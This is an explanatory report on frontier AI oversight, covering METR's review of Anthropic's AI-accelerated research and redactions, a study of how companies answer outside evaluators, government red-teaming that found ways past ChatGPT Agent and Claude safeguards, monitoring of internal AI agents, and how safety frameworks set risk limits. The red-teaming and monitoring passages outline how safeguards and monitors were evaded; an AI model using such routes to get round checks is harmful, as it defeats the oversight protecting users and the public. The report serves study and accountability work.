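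METR gave other reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and a model can improve quickly at those without improving as much at vaguer work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like a speed-up. But METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates appeared to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

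The evidence makes some acceleration likely, since most of METR's estimates are well above 1 and its staff had seen much more than the index. It also went against expectations. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the evidence is too weak to distinguish 1.7 from 2.1, as Anthropic's threshold requires.

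### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It first looked for other causes. Anthropic had been using more computing power to train its models every year, but METR was confident that this growth had not sped up enough to explain the change. Rodriguez relays that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

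In interviews, staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and made few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that these would soon become more important. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but they are weak support for the figure of 80% because people easily misjudge their own productivity. Better support may exist, but Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning on this point from the public version.

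The 80% affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Suppose the company is progressing at twice its old rate, so that each year brings one extra year of progress. If AI is responsible for 80% of that extra year, AI alone has raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one. For AI alone to double the rate, the overall rate would have to be 2.25 times the old one. That figure is above METR's best guess but well within its plausible range.

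Anthropic's August statement concerned what AI was contributing, and so does Rodriguez's description of the threshold. On that reading, METR's public figures put Anthropic slightly below the threshold. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed it already. Both positions are reasonable given the uncertainty.

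### Low risk, but perhaps past the threshold

METR's second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's claims about the models the company had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then.

These two findings are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. AI can double the pace of research while people still make the important decisions and check the results. McCandlish noted that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training a model without human help. If that changes, progress could become much faster within months, and a company that waited until then to improve its security might act too late.

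The difference matters because Anthropic's planned protections should already have been in place if the July models were above the threshold, however low the risk was. If the models were below it, the company still had time to prepare the protections. METR's agreement about the risk therefore does not settle whether Anthropic was keeping to its own plan.

METR could also compare the public risk report with a private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been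 more informative to readers than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's public statement was literally true of its central estimate. But a reader would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the company knew it was below the threshold, when it privately considered it plausible that it was above. Nobody can measure the acceleration to within 0.03, so whether the public heard that the threshold was still ahead or that Anthropic might have reached it depended on the wording. METR could not have detected the difference without access to the private version.

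This does not prove that Anthropic set out to mislead. Anthropic invited METR in, showed it the less flattering version and let it publish the criticism. METR's October estimate also does not prove that the August claim was false, because the estimate includes models that Anthropic finished training after 15 July.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

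The omissions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the limits that might stop the acceleration from continuing. METR said it saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data in the next 12 months. It also said that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in this conclusion. Readers can't see what changed METR's understanding or judge whether further information might change it again. Yet predictions that AI will soon improve itself without human help depend more on whether there are bottlenecks than on the 1.9 figure.

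METR acknowledged that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Because the public cannot examine this evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach its own conclusions, it has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal for such an important question. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers what is missing.

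McCandlish replied the same day, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

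The safety reason is serious. If a way of using AI agents doubles the speed of research, describing it in public could help every competitor do the same. But Anthropic would also delete the same passages for the commercial reason, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders can't tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that a stronger case exists than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR's remark about several plausible interpretations suggests that the unpublished evidence is less clear-cut than he implies. He would have liked fewer redactions but preferred this report to none, and he wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. A less drastic option, which would also keep the redacted details from competitors, would be to let a second evaluator with different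 funders read the 100 pages under the same confidentiality terms and say publicly whether it agrees.

Anthropic has since accepted tighter limits on what it can redact from other work. On 15 October, while the assessment was still under way, it announced that six METR employees would get access to its systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments under this arrangement without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited material, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. McCandlish said the November report was separate from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. A similar study under the newer terms might show readers much more, depending on how broadly Anthropic interprets those exceptions.

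### Safeguards and the promised follow-up

Some of the monitoring that Anthropic planned to have by the threshold was already running in August. The company disclosed in September that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before they took it. The monitor examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those transcripts reached a person.

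These figures show that the monitoring covered a great deal of activity, but not how many harmful actions it missed, and METR's staff member had found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring earlier in the year. The figures also do not measure whether the models had become harder to steal, which was the other protection tied to the threshold.

In his reply to METR, McCandlish promised a further report "in the coming weeks". He said it would include Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing, an account of where the company stood under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. To answer METR's review, Anthropic would need to say whether it now considers the threshold crossed and, if so, which planned protections were in place when it was crossed.

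## Whether companies act on what outside evaluators find

Anthropic promised METR a public reply, and such replies appear to be rare. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* at Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. They found a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response to only 25 of 179 significant risks that outsiders had reported. The count is better evidence of what the public can trace than of what companies actually do.

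### From 449 reports to 179 risks

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, not all of which called for a company to act.

The study's first filter kept adverse findings that came from evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard. Suppose an outside team reports that Tarn, Fellside's model, translates contracts better than its predecessor, that chatbots in general flatter their users, and that Tarn will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen if someone words the request a certain way. Only the pathogen finding would pass, because better translation isn't adverse and the remark about flattery doesn't concern a particular model.

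The researchers used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so a company can't easily object that the researchers invented the risks. But a harm that the frameworks don't cover would not count, even if an evaluator had demonstrated it well.

The second filter kept findings that met criteria for significant risk. The researchers had set these criteria in advance, which made it harder to choose cases to suit a conclusion.

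| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 | – |
| Adverse findings that may show a credible hazard | 211 | 19% |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% |
| Of these, findings without a specific, proportionate public response | 154 | 86% |

A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the outside evaluation. A statement that Fellside "continually improves its safeguards" would be too vague, but a statement that it had retrained Tarn's filter because of the outside team's report would probably count. The response also had to be proportionate, which requires judgement. One reader might accept a filter that blocks the reported wording, while another might want Fellside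 to deal with every similar wording.

The researchers also found documented uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action. So governments rarely required a change when companies did not respond.

### Faults that OpenAI and Anthropic say they fixed

Some companies have described repairs in detail. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the US government's CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

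OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two faults that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the faults useless to an attacker, but then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

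Starting in May 2025, the British institute worked with OpenAI for months, attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the institute attacked them again, and the two teams met about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforces its rules, and some to further training of the programs that detect dangerous content. OpenAI does not say what happened to each report, so readers can't tell whether it fixed every weakness.

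The institute kept attacking, so it also tested the repairs. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing an attack that worked against the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes weaknesses that the two institutes found in the classifiers protecting Claude against jailbreaks, some before Anthropic released the models and others afterwards. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses. In one case it redesigned its safeguards instead, because a patch would have stopped one attack without fixing the underlying weakness. When it published the account, it was still using another finding to improve its defences.

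The two governments issued statements about this work but left the details to the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the companies had described "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to their posts. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. Neither statement reports a separate test of the fixes. But both institutes knew what they had found and would have been unlikely to recommend accounts they knew to be false.

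These cases are good evidence that outside testing can lead to real improvements, but the problems were unusually easy to act on. The faults threatened OpenAI's own customers or weakened defences that the companies wanted to work, and the engineers could repair many of them without giving up anything valuable. A finding that a model deceives its users might require expensive retraining, and a finding that it has crossed a capability threshold might delay its release. A one-day repair of a security hole is weak evidence of how a company would respond to findings like these.

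### How many responses the study could have missed

OpenAI covers more than a dozen weaknesses in a few sentences, so an outsider could not match most of them to a repair, even if OpenAI had repaired them all. If the institute had published each weakness as a separate finding, many would probably have been among the 154 findings without a specific response.

Companies can have good reasons not to disclose a repair. A description may show attackers where to look for similar faults, and a lawyer may advise against admitting that the fault existed. A company might also fix a problem in its next model and present the result as a general improvement, without crediting the people who found it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI said that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers, so readers could not connect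 any later change at xAI to a particular tester's findings.

A company may also decide that a finding doesn't matter much. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure test results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. If Tarn misbehaves only when testers give it a set of tools that no customer can use, Fellside might reasonably spend its time on a more likely danger. The study's definition of a response requires a mitigation, so Fellside would count as not having responded even if it published an excellent explanation. OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of the outside advice on its gpt-oss tests, which lets readers judge whether the company was right but isn't a response under this definition.

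Companies may have had too little time to act on some of the newest findings. A fault that an evaluator reported at the end of August 2026 had been public for less than three months when the study came out. That is plenty of time to change a filter, but possibly too little to train a new model.

The study also covers only findings that became public. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require evaluators to get the company's written approval before they publish. Anything they discover by using an unreleased model is confidential until the model is released. An evaluator could find a serious fault and OpenAI could fix it before release without the fault or the repair ever appearing in a report, and the case would not be among the study's 1,120 findings. The 86% figure therefore doesn't measure how companies respond to private findings. They may respond better, because they can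 fix the problem without embarrassment, or worse, because nobody is watching.

Some of the possible errors make the companies look better than they are. For the 25 documented responses, the public often has only the company's word that the repair worked. A company can also repair a fault properly and then accidentally reintroduce it in a later version.

No one knows how many of the 154 findings led to action that the public couldn't trace. If a quarter did, the share of the 179 risks without any action would fall from 86% to 64%, and if half did, it would fall to 43%. Companies would have acted on a majority of the 179 only if they had dealt with at least 65 of the 154 without leaving a record that met the definition. That would be a lot of unrecorded work, but it is possible because announcements like OpenAI's group many repairs together.

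If other researchers reread the evidence and accepted ten more responses as specific and proportionate, the 86% would fall by about 5.6 percentage points. They would have to reclassify 65 findings before most of the significant risks had an adequate public response. The claim that companies seldom answer in a traceable way could therefore hold even if researchers disagreed with many of the coding decisions, but public documents can't show whether companies ignore most findings.

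Developers' internal records could show whether companies act on outside evaluators' findings. For each finding, an auditor would need to know when the company received it, who decided what to do, what changed and whether anyone tested the change. The auditor could check a random sample of 40 instead of all 154 findings. If half of the sample had led to a repair, the 95% margin of error for the whole group would be about 13 percentage points. The companies could share these records in confidence and let the auditor publish only the totals.

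Evaluators could also repeat their original tests on the models now on sale, without the developers' help. If an attack still works, the developer has not fixed the fault, even if it recorded a fix. An attack might fail because the developer fixed the fault deliberately, because the newer model is better in general, or because the developer trained it on the published test. Retests would therefore show which dangers remain, and the developer's internal records would show whether the outside finding led to the change.

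### A duty to reply, a deadline and a check

Patricia Paskov, director of standards at AVERI, told NPR that evaluations can lead to repeated rounds of testing and fixes before a developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI and the British institute voluntarily worked this way in 2025. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently.

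The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees two of those industries, has all of these mechanisms. When its inspectors find problems at a drug factory, they leave the managers a written list. The company normally has 15 working days to answer if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding on further action. For serious violations, the FDA can send a warning letter, which it usually publishes. The letter normally asks the company to explain within another 15 working days what it has corrected and when it will finish the rest. The agency formally closes the case only after verifying the corrections, often by inspecting the factory again.

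An FDA warning letter works because the company has a legal duty to correct the violations, and the FDA can ask a court to let it seize products or to order a halt to production. The letter alone does not force the company to reply. An AI evaluator that finds a developer has ignored a warning can usually only say so, and only if its contract allows it.

Suppose similar rules applied when an outside team found that Tarn would explain how to grow a pathogen. Fellside would have 15 working days to say whether it accepted the finding, what it would change and by when. If it disagreed, it would have to give its reasons. The outside team would then try to get the instructions from the repaired model, using both the original wording and new ones, and report whether it succeeded. At present, Fellside could acknowledge the finding without changing anything.

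A single deadline makes more sense for replies than for repairs. OpenAI needed a day to close a security hole, but a redesign like Anthropic's can take much longer. A deadline that suited the redesign would give a company far too long to fix the hole. In its reply, the company could give a date for each repair and list any temporary restrictions, such as turning off a feature until the repair is ready.

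The check should also cover more than the attack the evaluator reported. If Fellside only blocks the original wording, the team's first test will pass even though the danger remains. Anthropic recognised this problem when it chose a redesign over a patch.

Applying the FDA's system to AI would face the same obstacles as applying Gujarat's auditing reform, because developers mostly write their own thresholds and there are few evaluators. A developer that dislikes the duty to reply can also avoid it by no longer inviting outside evaluators.

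Companies sometimes withdraw access they once praised. In its 2025 account, Anthropic recommended letting government testers examine safeguards before they went live. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 the company left the AI Security Institute out of the pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute may still find faults later, but it can no longer help Anthropic fix them before launch. A duty to reply to evaluators' findings would not have helped here, because there were none. Such a duty needs to come with a right of access for evaluators, at least for the most capable models.

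Developers could adopt much of this without a law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing evaluators' findings and overseeing the response. The developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and how, and report its progress periodically. Embedded evaluators would stay continuously, so they could test whether the fixes kept working. Casper co-wrote both this paper and the Belfer Center study, so their agreement is not independent.

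A senior employee still works for the company and may not want to delay a profitable release. Charnock and colleagues would therefore send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board. If that failed too, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body. This would achieve little unless the government could act on them. Even a law that requires an annual outside audit, as Illinois's SB 315 does, leaves open who makes the company act on the result.

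The easiest of their proposals to carry out may be the most useful in the short term. Evaluators would publish a report at least every three months that includes the recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. Researchers could then count unanswered findings instead of searching company documents for signs of a fix. A company that had quietly fixed a fault would also have a reason to tell the evaluator, who could check the fix and take the item off the list.

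## What a safety framework should contain

Outsiders can more easily hold a developer to account for acting on a finding if the developer said in advance how it would respond. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain how to write such a promise, using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first identifies the risks from its models and decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then sets measurable levels for dangerous abilities and for safeguards, and stops work if the safeguards fall short. Campos and most of the co-authors work at SaferAI. Researchers there later turned this scheme into the 65 criteria of *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, so the two works represent a single view of what a framework needs.

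### Known and unknown risks

A developer should start with the risks that researchers have already described, such as those in the AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue. Campos and colleagues would let it leave out a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and only if it records the reason. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the studies of these risks methodologically immature. That reason would not be enough under this rule, because a lack of good studies doesn't mean scientists agree that a risk is negligible.

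Staff and outsiders should probe the model without a fixed list of harms, to find dangers that nobody has thought of yet and that no catalogue can therefore include. This is called open-ended red teaming. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. Even if a developer had kept dangerous papers out of the training data, a user could paste them into a conversation and ask for help with them. The developer would then have to revise its account of how the model could contribute to a biological attack. The company should state in its framework who will do this probing, what expertise, time and access they will have, and how it will respond to what they find.

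### How a risk becomes a harm

To know what to test, Fellside needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how Tarn might help hackers cause damage. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation build these models in two directions. An event tree starts with one event and follows what could happen next. For example, a criminal asks Tarn to find a flaw in hospital software, Tarn finds one, the criminal turns it into a working attack, and the hospital's staff fail to notice. A fault tree starts with the disaster, such as a hospital losing its computers, and works back through everything that could have caused it. Working backwards might reveal another route, such as a thief stealing Tarn's weights and removing its safeguards.

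The company can then estimate the chance of each step and test the steps that Tarn might make easier. Campos and colleagues suggest using expert surveys to connect test results with real harm. Specialists would name the hacking task a model must be able to complete before it raises a criminal group's chance of planting malicious software in a large American company by 10 percentage points. A score on such tasks would be a better measure of real danger than an ordinary benchmark score. xAI's 2025 framework divides making a biological or chemical weapon into five steps, and the company aims its safeguards at the bottlenecks, where they would hinder an attacker most.

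*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes grading companies on whether they explain how their measures would keep risk acceptable, whether evidence supports the explanation, and whether experts find it credible. Evidence matters because a plausible account of harm can still be wrong. The paper gives expert agreement less weight than experiments, since experts may share a bias.

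### How much risk to tolerate

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. It differs from a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do rather than how likely it is to harm anyone. Campos and colleagues want companies to state the tolerance as a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in damage. Where severity is hard to measure, a company could describe the event in words and put a number only on its probability. In one of their examples, a company accepts no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

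A safety framework should state both how severe a harm must be to count and what chance of that harm the company would accept. OpenAI's 2025 framework counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. It did not give an acceptable chance of such harm, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI would release a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, or one in a hundred.

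Multiplying probability and severity into a single figure loses information. A 1% annual chance of losing $500 million and a 0.001% annual chance of losing $500 billion both amount to an expected loss of $5 million a year, but a country could recover from the smaller loss far more easily. A company should therefore publish both the probability and the severity. Readers also need to consider the period a probability covers, because a 10% chance per year becomes about 65% over ten years if nothing changes. Five developers that each allowed a 1% annual risk would together allow an annual risk of almost 5%.

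Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. An AI regulator could also limit the total risk from all developers, which no company can do alone. Until a regulator acts, the researchers want each company to choose a figure, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

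A company that releases a model decides how much risk to accept, whether or not it publishes a figure. When Fellside releases Tarn with certain safeguards, it accepts whatever risk remains, but without a published figure, nobody outside knows how large it thinks that risk is. Publishing one would also let outsiders notice if the company later decided to accept more.

### Matching safeguards to the danger

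Nobody can observe a 1% annual risk directly, so Campos and colleagues recommend that the company measure two things instead. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and a key control indicator is a sign that safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop. The company sets a level for each, and if the model reaches the risk level, its safeguards must meet at least the control level.

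In a fictional example, if a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking tests, its developer must protect the weights at level 3 on a scale of how hard they are to steal. This is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% per year.

A simple calculation shows how such levels depend on one another. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose criminals make 50 serious attempts a year to use Tarn for a major attack, and any attempt that gets past the safeguards has a 2% chance of causing $500 million in damage. Without safeguards, the chance of at least one such disaster in a year would be:

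1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 64%

Fellside will tolerate only 1%. If its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the chance of disaster per attempt falls to 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and the annual risk becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^50 ≈ 1%

Fellside should therefore require its safeguards to stop at least 99% of attempts. If a more capable model had a 4% chance of causing the damage instead of 2%, Fellside would have to either stop 99.5% of attempts or accept an annual risk of about 2%. If it could do neither, it would have to keep the model less capable. Any two of tolerance, ability and safeguards determine the third. Campos and colleagues expect that companies will mostly have to limit ability, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks.

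The accuracy of the result depends on the assumptions. If criminals make 200 attempts instead of 50, the risk rises to about 4%, even if neither Tarn nor its safeguards change. Campos and colleagues therefore want companies to track changes outside the model too, such as criminals' growing use of AI. They also acknowledge that it remains difficult to quantify how a model's abilities translate into risk.

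A safety margin allows for some of this uncertainty. Alaga and colleagues say a company can create one by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level or by using stronger safeguards than that level requires. They warn that the drawbacks of such precautions can outweigh the reduction in risk. A company also has to test often enough to notice when a model is approaching the dangerous level. Naver, for example, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold.

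The right control indicator depends on the danger. For theft, it might be a security level that outsiders have checked. For misuse by customers, it might be how often jailbreaks succeed in tests or how many succeed each month in real use. Neither helps much with a model that might work against its developer. If such a model is capable of serious harm, the company needs evidence that it won't cause any. One possible measure is the share of the model's internal components whose workings researchers can explain. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method that could provide strong guarantees, so they asked companies to publish credible plans for developing one.

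A numerical limit can still be loose. According to METR, xAI's 2025 framework let the company release a system if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. At a rate of 1 in 20, someone who asked 14 independent questions would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. xAI also limited dishonesty to less than half of the cases in a test called MASK. Outsiders could check both limits and argue that they were too loose.

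### If the safeguards are not ready

The company also has to say what it will do if its safeguards fail their test. Campos and colleagues think it should stop developing the model until the safeguards are good enough. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, restricts the release if it can't protect a model against misuse, and pauses further development of the model's abilities if it can't protect the weights against theft. This distinction is sensible, because keeping a model off the market doesn't prevent anyone from stealing it.

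Magic, which develops coding models, also promises that if its models score above 50% on a coding benchmark before it has adequate tests for dangerous abilities, it will halt development until it has them. Without such a rule, a company could avoid crossing a threshold by being slow to build the test for it.

A model already in use needs a different rule. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company found that such a model needed stronger protection and no temporary measure was good enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one. If the weakness was in security, it would delete the model's weights. Version 3, from February 2026, replaced that policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, a change the company explained at length.

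Early preparation makes a pause less likely. Campos and colleagues want companies to do most of this work before a model's final training run. Developers can use scaling laws, which describe how ability grows with computing power, to predict which thresholds the model will cross. That gives them time to improve security, which can be slow. Staff also don't have to choose safeguards just before a release, when the pressure to compromise is greatest.

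### Who decides, who objects and who checks

Someone has to apply these rules, even when a release is late. Campos and colleagues want each major risk to have an owner, a senior manager responsible for it. A different executive, often called the chief risk officer, should run the process and challenge the owners but not make their decisions. If Fellside's head of product did both jobs, she would be checking her own decisions while trying to meet a launch date. A board committee should oversee both executives, and internal auditors should report to that committee, not to the managers whose work they inspect.

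In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, with or without the group's involvement, and the board can reverse it. Readers can therefore see that leadership or the board can stop a release, but that an objection from the advisers can't do so by itself.

Junior employees may notice a problem before any of these people, so they need a way to report it anonymously and protection from retaliation. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at every level have an incentive to pass on good news, so a company's leaders can end up underestimating the risk even if nobody lies to them.

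Outsiders should examine both the framework and the company's compliance with it. Alaga and colleagues want independent experts to review the framework while the company is drafting it and after each update. They also want auditors to check regularly, perhaps once a year, that the company is following it. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its main procedures. A company could pass such a review by completing every report on time, even if its filter didn't work.

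The Frontier Model Forum describes a broader kind of review that follows a company's reasoning from its test results to its conclusion that a model is safe. The reviewer might discover that the company had treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. This review can't reveal mistakes in how the company's staff ran the tests, so someone also needs to repeat the most important tests.

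### Reports and a log of changes

Campos and colleagues propose that the company record all of this in a risk register that every employee can consult. The register would list each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, both indicators, and a plan with dates and resources. They also want the company to tell the public about its risks and how it manages them, and to report incidents to a regulator or an industry body. Alaga and colleagues say the framework itself should contain enough detail for another organisation to carry it out independently.

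Companies have to revise their frameworks as models and tests change, so a framework should include a log showing the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each change. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The next version referred only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. METR's wide range of estimates at Anthropic suggests that a doubling is hard to measure, which might be a good reason to drop the number. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists this among changes that companies made without clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind had learned something or relaxed its standard.

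### A vague clause, rewritten

Fellside's framework promises added safeguards if a model can meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. In the kind of language companies often use, the clause might read:

> If our evaluations suggest that a model could meaningfully help people develop biological weapons, we will apply appropriate safeguards. We may consider delaying its release until we are satisfied that the remaining risk is acceptable.

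Under such a clause, Fellside's committee had to decide whether Tarn's lead of 25 percentage points in the student study was "meaningful". The following version, whose numbers are all invented, would have settled the question before the study began.

> Before releasing a model, we will ask at least 60 people with basic scientific training to plan a set of harmless stand-in procedures. Half will use the model without its safeguards, and half will use only an internet search. If the model group gets at least 10 percentage points more of the steps right, the rest of this paragraph applies. Our risk model puts the dangerous level at 20 points. We will add a filter that blocks conversations about making pathogens. An outside team will send the protected model 3,000 different requests for help making pathogens, including attempts to get around the filter. The filter passes if none produces a useful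 answer. It must pass before we release the model and within 60 days of the study's result. If it misses the deadline, we will restrict the model to our safety team and stop training more capable models until a filter passes. The chief scientist decides whether we have met these conditions. The chief risk officer can block the release. Only the board's safety committee can overrule that block, and it must publish its reasons within 30 days.

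The difference between the two groups is the key risk indicator, and the number of requests that get past the filter is the key control indicator. Tarn's lead of 25 points would trigger the safeguards without debate, and so would a lead of 12 points, because the safety margin allows for a study that underestimates the model. If 3,000 independent requests produce no failure, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.1%.

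| What an outsider wants to know | Under the vague clause | Under the rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model cross the threshold? | Depends on what the committee considers meaningful | Compare the two groups' scores |
| Did the company add the safeguard it promised? | The company promised no particular safeguard | Check whether the model has the filter |
| Does the safeguard work? | Depends on what satisfies the company | Ask whether any of the 3,000 requests succeeded |
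| Was the company late? | There is no deadline | Compare the dates of the study and the filter test |
| Who made the decision? | Unknown | The chief scientist, unless the risk officer or the board stepped in |

An outsider could make these checks only if Fellside published the scores and dates, so it should promise to do that too. But these numbers would not show whether the study was done well. Fellside might have given the students poor instructions for using Tarn, for example, which would make the model look less helpful. An outside evaluator would have to look at the study itself.

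The numbers could also be wrong. If the danger begins at a lead of 5 points, Fellside could keep every promise and still release a dangerous model. But a biologist who thinks 10 points is too high can challenge it with evidence, which is much harder to do when a company uses a word like "meaningful" instead of a number.

The vague clause does give Fellside useful flexibility. Suppose several people in the search group happened to have worked in a microbiology laboratory. They would score well and shrink the model's lead, perhaps to 8 points, and the rewritten clause would not apply even if everyone at Fellside knew the comparison was unfair. The company could solve this by allowing its managers to be more cautious than the rewritten clause requires, but not less cautious.

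### Where the lists of contents disagree

Several organisations have published lists of what a framework contains. METR's has nine elements: capability thresholds, protection of the weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting release, conditions for halting development, full elicitation, the timing of tests, accountability, and updates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* has five: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models, reducing risk, and governing the process. The GovAI rubric divides seven criteria into 21 indicators and grades each criterion from A to F. Nine indicators concern whether the company is able and likely to keep its promises, for example whether its safety staff have enough money and independence.

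The lists overlap considerably, but they differ on whether a company must quantify the risk it accepts and promise to stop if it exceeds that level.

| List | Purpose | Numerical limit on risk | Commitment to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | To apply methods from other industries | Required, at least for probability | Required for development if safeguards fall short |
| METR | To describe what companies have published | Not among the nine elements | Two elements, one for release and one for development |
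| Frontier Model Forum | To record a preliminary consensus among its members | Optional | Expected for development or public release |
| Alaga and colleagues | To grade a framework's quality | No indicator requires one | No indicator requires one |

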